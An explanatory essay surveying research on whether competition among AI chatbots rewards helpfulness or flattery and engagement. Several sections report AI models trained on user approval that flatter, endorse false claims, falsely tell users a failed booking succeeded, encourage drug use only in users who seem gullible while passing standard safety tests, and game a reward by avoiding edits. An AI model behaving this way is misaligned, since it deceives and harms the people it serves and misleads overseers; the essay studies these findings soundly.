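# Does competition between AI models reward helpfulness or engagement?

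## How users' choices feed back into models

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to users. Companies revise these models often and decide which revisions to keep partly by watching how users react. Users also switch from one company's chatbot to another's. Over many revisions, these choices create selection pressure, making some traits more common in later models and others rarer. The question is whether this pressure favours models that help people or models that please people and keep them coming back.

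Experiments so far don't show that people always prefer whatever helps them most, or that they always prefer flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make a series of decisions, some with advice from an ordinary chatbot and some with advice from a version told to agree and flatter more. People rated the more flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta to earn more "Love" reactions. It did, but its helpfulness score fell. Both results can be right. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter about as much as users like. If so, more flattery would put people off, but we would learn little from that about how chatbots reached their present level.

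### One base model, many versions

A developer begins with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. People wrote the text it learned from in many different styles, so its reply can be blunt, fawning or preachy. Fine-tuning is further training that gives the model a particular behaviour, style or skill. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

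Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe an idealised case in which training multiplies the base model's probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give a blunt reply or a flattering one, and the flattering reply's reward is one point higher. After training, the model flatters 73% of the time if β = 1 and 88% of the time if β = 2. If the blunt reply's reward were one point higher instead, the model would be blunt at those same rates.

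One base model can yield many versions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Meta's team trained three versions of its Llama model the same way except for the weight on heart reactions, which it set at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Versions like these are candidate models, from which the developer picks one to release.

### Four points where users' choices act

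Users' choices affect a model most directly when its developer turns their reactions into a reward signal for training. Meta's users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so Han and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance that a given reply would get one, and used that estimate as the reward. A training run took one to two days. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes a faster process at Cursor, which collects users' responses to the current version of its coding model, turns them into reward signals and adjusts the model. The whole cycle, from collecting reactions to releasing a new version, takes about five hours. The developer controls the whole process, and users have no say in how it uses their reactions.

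Users' choices can also influence a model before release, through A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. Meta's team tested its three candidates this way, with at least a million prompts for each. The candidate with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the one with a heavy weight received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores, which the team measured separately, fell by 4% and 16%.

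This step is slower because its pace depends on how often developers release updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. The developer again makes the final decision and can misjudge. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days. Developers can sometimes also reject a candidate without testing it on users. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart-predicting model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the results of live tests, and Han and colleagues propose using those scores, alongside other checks, to block releases.

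With public rankings, the choice is partly outside the developer's control. On LM Arena, the best-known voting site, visitors put the same question to two models and pick the answer they prefer, and their votes rank the models. An outside organisation runs the vote, but developers decide what to enter, and OpenAI tested an anonymous version of GPT-4o there before its release. Sam Schechner and colleagues reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that OpenAI watched the ranking closely (reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). In a memo to staff, chief executive Sam Altman called for better use of user signals and wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". A ranking can change as quickly as votes arrive, but it affects a model's behaviour only when a developer trains or picks the next version with the ranking in mind.

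Switching between chatbots is the slowest way users' choices feed back into models. Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026) cites figures from the app-tracking firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot app users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. By the end of 2025, 20% of chatbot users used at least two such apps, up from 5% two years earlier. No single company controls this switching, and losing users hurts its business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 and still had trouble keeping subscribers.

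Market share is a very imprecise measure of how a model behaves. ChatGPT's share fell in a year when visits to its website grew by 50%, because rivals grew faster. Some of Google's gains followed the success of an image generator. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) mentions a jump in uninstalls after OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense, which was unrelated to the quality of ChatGPT's advice.

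Users can give a thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, but they may cancel a subscription only after months of finding out whether the replies were any good. Cancellations are therefore more likely to reflect how much the model helped, but they come late and also depend on everything else about the product. A five-hour loop could in principle run more than 1,700 times in the year it took ChatGPT's share to fall that far.

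### Help, engagement, retention and sycophancy

From here on, helpfulness means how far a reply serves what the user would endorse on reflection, even when that involves hearing an unwelcome truth. Nobody can measure this directly, so developers use measurable proxies. One is the helpfulness score that fell in Meta's experiment, which came from a model trained on expert annotators' comparisons of replies. The lower score means those experts would probably have liked the replies less, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the replies were less helpful.

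Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured in messages, time spent or return visits. It reveals little about why they use it. Nolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that Claude's app had the highest average time per daily user in January 2026, at 34.7 minutes. Those users could have been getting a lot of work done, or they could have been better off stopping sooner.

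Meta's team counts a user as retained if they are active between the eighth and fourteenth day after first use. A ten-percentage-point higher rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. This is a correlation, and the team's statistical controls cannot rule out that people who enjoy chatbots are more likely both to click hearts and to return.

Meta's experiment gives a reason to distinguish pleasing users from retaining them, because its training raised approval in a way that, if anything, cut conversations short. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so training on hearts produced models that asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In the heavily weighted version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn.

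Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant, but researchers use the word in several ways. Shapira and colleagues measure only the endorsement of a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the ways of measuring sycophancy and found no settled line between it and personalisation, the ordinary practice of fitting a reply to the person. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Anyone who claims that selection makes models "more sycophantic" therefore needs to specify the measure.

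Whether a user's rating rewards helpfulness depends on what the user is able to notice. Suppose a user pastes in a job application letter and asks whether it is ready to send. If the letter is good, a helpful model and a model that praises every letter will both reply "Yes, send it". If the second paragraph names the wrong company, the helpful model will point that out, while the other will still reply "Yes, send it". A user who has missed the mistake may well give that reply a thumbs-up. They might then hear nothing from the employer for a month and never learn why, so even slower signals would not correct the rating. A user who spots the mistake a minute later will rate the same reply very differently.

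### The arithmetic of selection

A small example shows how much this matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real product. A developer has twenty candidate models, which vary independently in helpfulness h and flattery f. Both traits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Users give each candidate a score:

score = a·h + b·f + noise

The noise also has a standard deviation of 1. Here a is how strongly users' scores respond to real help, and b is how strongly they reward flattery. If users cannot tell good advice from bad, a is small no matter how much they want good advice. The developer releases the candidate with the highest score.

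With twenty candidates, the top score lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected gain in helpfulness is 1.87 × a / √(a² + b² + 1), and its expected gain in flattery is the same expression with b on top in place of a. Holding b at 0.5 gives these results, in standard deviations:

| a (response to real help) | Helpfulness gain, one round | Flattery gain, one round | After five rounds (helpfulness / flattery) |
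|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.2 / 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 / 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 / 4.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 / 4.2 |

Selection raises both helpfulness and flattery in every row but the last, so a developer could truthfully report that users' choices had made its model more useful while a critic truthfully complained that they had made it more flattering. Flattery rises by 0.6 to 0.8 whether users are good judges or hopeless ones, but the gain in helpfulness falls from 1.2 to nothing as their judgement worsens. Better judgement mostly increases helpfulness and does much less to limit flattery, because users still reward flattery when they see it.

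A bigger A/B test does not fix this either, because it helps the developer find the candidate that users like without changing why they like it. When a = 0.2, removing the noise entirely raises the flattery gain from 0.8 to 1.7 and the helpfulness gain from 0.3 to 0.7, but the ratio between them stays the same.

The last column assumes that the developer fine-tunes twenty new candidates around each winner, with the same spread as before, and that users keep scoring the same way. Gains then add up, so a modest tilt in one round becomes a large difference after five. The assumption about users is less likely to hold. If models take on work that users find harder to check, *a* falls from round to round. If flattery starts to annoy users, *b* falls too, and could turn negative. That would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people disliked the extra flattery.

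The example also assumes that the two traits are independent, but real traits may be correlated. Suppose the correlation is −0.5, so more helpful candidates tend to flatter less. With a at 1, the winner still gains about 1.1 in helpfulness but now gains nothing in flattery. With a at 0.2, flattery rises by 0.7 and helpfulness falls by about 0.1, so users select against helpfulness even though they value it.

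Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for how picking the best of N replies from one model changes the traits of the reply chosen. The expected change in any trait g is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of that model's possible replies that score no higher than a given reply. A trait increases if it tends to occur with very high scores and decreases if it tends to occur with low ones. The same algebra applies to picking among models.

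The researchers also tested whether selecting replies by score increases or reduces sycophancy in practice. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the top-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the others it made sycophancy less common. Because reward models were scoring replies generated for the test, the percentage is of little use for estimating what happens in everyday conversations. But the results are decent evidence that the same selection procedure can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

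Finally, the example leaves out developers' power to refuse to release the version users like most. A developer that rejects every candidate above some level of flattery limits flattery whatever users prefer. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it and monitors it afterwards. At one point, its reward had pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the model was not penalised for code it did not write. Because staff were tracking the rate of edits, they noticed it dropping and changed the reward. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks in April 2025, and although some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, the company went with the users' ratings.

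## The view that the market rewards flattery and time spent

Some critics expect episodes like OpenAI's to recur, because they think the cause lies in the market rather than in one company's mistake. Their argument has four premises:

1. People like agreement in the moment.
2. People often can't tell good advice from pleasant advice.
3. Developers measure what people like and come back to, then train and choose models accordingly.
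4. Developers who decline to do this lose users to rivals.

If all four are true, chatbots should become more flattering and harder to put down, even if nobody at the companies wants that.

David Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, warns that as competition grows "developers may feel compelled to prioritize engagement metrics and market share". The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, blames the companies more directly and writes of sycophancy that "it's a design decision by the companies". A company could simply decide to stop if Schneier is right, but it would lose users by stopping if Rozado is right. Only the fourth premise includes this loss of users.

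The academic paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) makes a similar case. It describes a conflict between users' preferences, which shape developers' incentives, and the risks to people who rely on AI for personal guidance. Many of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) believed that sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. Others blamed the people who rate replies during training, and some blamed users. These beliefs are weak evidence of the actual cause, since users can't see how companies make these decisions.

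### People like agreement in the moment

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. The researchers used those labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices:

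probability of preferring A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are level. Each α is the weight that people seem to give that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. (A reward model learns to predict which reply people will prefer.)

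Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors that crowdworkers would prefer a reply, though not always the strongest. But they also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. An effect this small is worrying only if training or repeated selection magnifies it.

Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether optimizing for a reward model makes a chatbot more likely to flatter users. When they used the reward model behind Claude 2, an older Anthropic chatbot, to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But when Anthropic used the same reward model in reinforcement learning, the chatbot became more likely to repeat such mistakes.

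These findings are dated, because the chatbots were from the 2023 generation and the dataset was older still. They also don't show whether the agreement was deserved, since a good reply will agree with a user who says something true. To separate deserved from undeserved agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Their paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, covers three datasets of human choices: the Anthropic dataset; data from the voting site Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena), where people judge replies to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

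The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

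The preferred reply was usually no more agreeable than the other, and much of the remaining preference for agreement was for agreeing with people who were right. This weakens the claim that people generally want flattery. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the largest of the nine figures, and those voters most resemble ordinary customers, because they chose their own questions and weren't accountable to anyone. The preference for agreement on that site also rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones, while among the Anthropic crowdworkers it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

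So the first premise is true of some people in some situations, including some where agreement can do real damage. A developer who wants less agreement can change who rates the responses.

### Pleasant advice can pass for good advice

People's preference for agreement would matter less if they noticed when it was misleading them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether they do, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception with two truthful replies, one that only said the user was wrong and one that also explained why.

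Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive falsehood higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction over the falsehood, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

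The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. They sometimes couldn't tell which reply was true, and a user who already believes the falsehood would probably find it harder. On the other hand, users at home can check facts, which the crowdworkers could not, and the researchers had selected each false reply from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing. The experiment shows that very persuasive sycophantic replies can mislead people, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots do this.

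It also shows that a weak judge lets through far more sycophancy. The researchers took a version of Claude instructed to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions and had a judge pick the best. With a perfect judge of truth, about 25% of the winning replies were still sycophantic, because for some misconceptions the model rarely or never produced a correction. With Claude 2's reward model as the judge, about 75% were sycophantic.

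Schneier cites a study in which participants found flattering and objective answers equally neutral, which would support this premise more strongly than anything in Sharma's experiment. Even so, a reply can favour the user's view and still be useful. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment was sycophantic, but talking to it made people's decisions less polarised on average.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

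A developer who has no interest in exploiting anyone, and measures engagement only to learn what users want, can still misread them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

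The paper models each user as having an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The reflective self's judgement determines what counts as the user's real benefit. The paper is about feeds of posts and videos, but the same reasoning can apply to a chatbot if we treat each reply as an item in the feed.

Four quantities determine what happens:

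- v is the average value of a reply to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with that time.
- q is the chance, after each reply, that the reflective self still has something to gain by continuing.
- p is the chance that a reply hooks the impulsive self, so that the user carries on regardless. The authors call this moreishness.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the user is getting something worthwhile. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) replies on average, and each is worth v − W after subtracting the value of the user's time. In the second, the user has what they came for but keeps going as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. This lasts p/(1 − p) replies on average, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives:

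session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both figures are zero.

In an example with invented numbers, someone uses a chatbot to plan the week's meals. Each useful reply is worth 2, the user's time is worth 1 per reply, and after each reply there is an 80% chance that the user still has something useful to ask (q = 0.8). At first, nothing in the replies tempts the user to continue (p = 0). The developer then tries two kinds of change. Adding a tempting offer to the end of each reply raises p, and making the chatbot useful for more of the user's questions raises q.

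| Version | p | q | Replies per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Some tempting offers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Better tempting offers | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Best tempting offers | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Useful for more questions | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two versions both double session length, so a developer who looks only at session length can't tell which one doubles the user's benefit and which one eliminates it.

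If the developer raises p to 0.85, the expected benefit turns negative and the user stops coming. In the developer's data, sessions get longer with every update until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

Moreishness can also help the user, though. A friendlier tone might make a chatbot harder to leave but also make its advice easier to follow. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, with six replies per session, and falls after that. The longest sessions, at nearly 14 replies, again give the user no benefit.

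This supports the third premise, but uncomfortably, because the harm can occur without greed or competition. But the same model gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly estimates what it will get. If two chatbots competed, the reflective self would choose the one with the greater benefit, even if its sessions were shorter. The harm comes from what a developer optimises for after the user opens the app.

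Flattery could weaken this check. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot gave them good advice will overestimate the benefit of going back. The model leaves out that possibility, and because it is theoretical, it can't show how common any of these cases are among real chatbot users.

### What training on approval can produce

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more simulated users and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

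They built four settings in which a bad reply could earn a good rating:

- **Therapy:** users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to drug use, and rated the chatbot well if it gave that support. It learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice:** users were unsure about a harmful step, such as trying a drug, and gave better ratings later if they took it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
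- **Politics:** users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This is less surprising given that the researchers had designed the ratings to reward it, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. A more important result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Those users' descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and treated the other 98% appropriately.

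A developer could easily miss this. After training on a user population that was 2% susceptible, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test that compares average ratings would also look fine, because most users would have had no complaints.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's safety scores, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

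None of the users were real, a gap that later evidence partly fills. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that a classifier had flagged for their potential to disempower the user. These received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, in every category of disempowerment studied. Real users do sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them, so a developer that trained on those ratings without a filter would risk reinforcing such replies.

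The result would not necessarily be as bad as in the simulation. Training on real users' heart reactions made Meta's chatbot less helpful and too quick to say goodbye, which is much less harmful than encouraging drug use. But Meta did not look for harm to a small group of users, so its experiment can't rule out the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues found.

### Sycophancy that starts before user feedback

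For several years, researchers commonly assumed that training on people's preferences was the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. They gave each version three sycophancy tests, for a total of nine comparisons, one for each model and test.

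Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Models trained only on example replies already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of social sycophancy, such as validating someone who behaved badly, the base models scored 41–53%, then 74–84% after training on example replies.

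Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues had already suspected something similar, because Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning started. Work by Shapira and colleagues helps explain why the starting point matters. They show mathematically that the effect of preference training on a yes-or-no trait depends partly on s × (1 − s), where s is how often the model shows the trait beforehand. If a model agrees with a false claim half the time, this product is 0.25. If it agrees 1% of the time, the product is about 0.01, and a moderate preference for agreement would have very little effect.

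This is a serious problem for the view that users' thumbs-up ratings created sycophancy. It is less of a problem for the market argument, which also covers how developers choose between finished versions, regardless of which stage of training made one more flattering. The three models in the study are also small research models, not commercial chatbots that companies keep adjusting based on how millions of people use them.

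Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's question, much as a chatbot with a memory feature might receive it. Inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points. Users may well like a chatbot that remembers them, so a company could add memory to compete and get more sycophancy as a side effect, even without training on ratings.

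### What happens when models compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the study that comes closest to testing competition itself. The title refers to an essay about races in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and that a 7.5% increase in social-media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These figures don't describe a market, though people often quote them as if they did.

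The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch from the description of an electronics product on Amazon. In the election task, it wrote a campaign statement from a real candidate's biography. In the social-media task, it wrote a post about a news article. The models were instructed to stay truthful. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

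For each training item, the model wrote two versions. A simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both versions, and each person picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it on the version that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback did the same but also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

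The researchers measured the gains by having each trained model compete with its untrained original before the simulated audience. The "6.3% increase in sales" means that this audience, which made no actual purchases, preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from equally good pitches. The researchers measured the harms by having GPT-4o check the messages against the source material for false or harmful content.

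The abstract pairs gains with harms from different models and training methods. For example, the 6.3% gain came from rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deception came from text feedback. The table shows results from the same trained model side by side.

| Task | Model and training | Win rate against original | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
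| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
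| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, about three more misleading pitches per thousand, is the weakest of the headline results. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two rounds the original and trained models had the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole increase comes from the remaining round.

The 188.6% rise in disinformation is much better supported. False posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, and the three rounds of grading agreed closely. But harm and success did not always increase together. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task even though its posts also became more popular, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without winning more customers.

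El and Zou repeated the work with audiences described by age, income and similar facts rather than life stories. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns increased on average, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement on social media fell slightly.

A common objection is that simulated audiences may not behave like people. El and Zou partly answered this by showing real people pairs of product descriptions. The trained Llama model's version won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the gains in persuasion are real, but it doesn't show that people would keep rewarding false claims after receiving the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

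The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the models were writing to persuade customers, voters and readers on behalf of someone else. When a chatbot helps its own user, the person who judges the reply also bears the consequences of the advice. One of the trained models invented a silicone watch case in a sales pitch, which would help the seller make the sale but disappoint the buyer. If an assistant invented the same detail for its own user, that user might come back annoyed.

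A narrower point about checking survives both objections. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions, so an invented detail could make a pitch more attractive without ever counting against it. Chatbot users are in a similar position when they ask about something they can't verify, so the same training could reward the same kind of invention there.

The study doesn't establish that rivals who hold back lose users. The competition in training was between two messages from the same model, with no companies, subscriptions or returning customers. Rozado's experiment is closer to the real market. He ran 2,400 simulated conversations in which a user pushed back on a chatbot's first answer, and newer models such as GPT-4.1 tended to flatter more than older ones such as GPT-3.5. The market argument predicts this trend, but Rozado calls the experiment informal, and better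 training data or a change in house style could also explain the result.

His results also pose a problem for the argument. Some models flattered the user in around 10% of their replies and others in more than half. Part of that gap reflects the models' ages. But if competition strongly penalized less flattering chatbots, the leading ones would probably flatter users about equally often. Such a wide gap suggests that developers still have considerable choice over how much their chatbots flatter. A company could test this directly by making its chatbot less flattering, changing nothing else and seeing whether users left.

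## The view that competition rewards useful models

People who expect competition to reward useful models argue that rivals can win users with better answers as well as with flattery. They accept that users enjoy praise, but doubt that it keeps anyone for long if the model's code doesn't run or its essays get bad marks.

### Why people might go back to what works

Users bear the consequences of the advice they take, which gives them a reason to drop a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. Switching is easy because a user can paste the same question into a rival's free version in seconds, and a growing minority already use more than one app. ChatGPT's falling market share suggests that even the market leader has to keep competing for users.

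A developer's mistakes can also drive away people who never saw them, because users complain in public, as they did about the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Extra flattery may not attract many users, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gave it lower ratings.

On this view, return visits are better evidence of usefulness than time spent. That fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a user's reflective self decides whether to open the app.

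But a user could also come back out of habit, because she has already paid for a subscription, or because the chatbot remembers her past conversations. She can easily take a single question to another chatbot, but switching is harder if she has a year of history in one app.

### How opposite biases can cancel

The argument so far assumes that at least one developer is trying to be useful. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* and ask whether a user could get good advice from several AI providers even if none of them wanted quite what she wants.

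The main example is a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies own or sponsor. Each company wants the patient to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the doctor values prescribing the right drug at 4 and the wrong one at 2. Each company assigns the same values but adds 3 if she prescribes its drug. The table shows a case where drug A is the right one.

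| | She prescribes A (right) | She prescribes B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's value | 4 | 2 |
| Company A's value | 7 | 2 |
| Company B's value | 4 | 5 |
| Average of the two companies | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Company B would rather the doctor prescribed the wrong drug. But one company or the other earns the 3-point bonus whatever she does, so the companies' average is exactly 1.5 higher than the doctor's value in both columns. The bonus therefore doesn't raise the average for one drug more than the other.

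The convex hull of a set of points is everything you can reach by taking weighted averages of them, using weights that are never negative and add up to one. For two points, it is the straight line between them, and for three it is a filled-in triangle. Here, each "point" is a provider's full list of values, with one number for every combination of what the user does and what turns out to be true. Collina and colleagues require the user's own list to lie close to the hull, apart from a constant:

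| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε, for every action a and every state of the world y

Each U is a provider's value, u is the user's value and the w's are the weights. The constant c doesn't affect anyone's choice, because it is the same for every action. The term ε is the largest remaining gap. In the doctor's case, the weights are both ½, c is −1.5 and ε is zero.

The providers and the user then play a game:

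1. Each provider commits to a model, which fixes how it will answer any question.
2. The user learns how all the models behave and works out the best way to question them.
3. A case comes up. The user and the models each have some information about it.
4. She talks to all the models, works out what is probably true and acts.

The providers care only about what the user does at the end. Collina and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing its own model while the others stayed the same. They prove that in every equilibrium the user does almost as well (within 2ε) as she would with a perfectly aligned model, one whose provider wants exactly what she wants.

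In the doctor's case, suppose neither model tells her anything useful, so she always prescribes A. When B is the right drug, company B gets 2, but it would get 7 if she knew the truth, so it has a reason to release a truthful model. More generally, if the user's value is a weighted average of the providers' values, anything that would make the user better off must also make at least one provider better off, and that provider will change its model.

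This proof also requires the outcome to be the same whichever provider tells the truth. That holds if a perfectly aligned model could tell the user exactly what to do. Collina and colleagues also prove a looser version, with some extra error, for a user who sometimes picks a slightly worse action.

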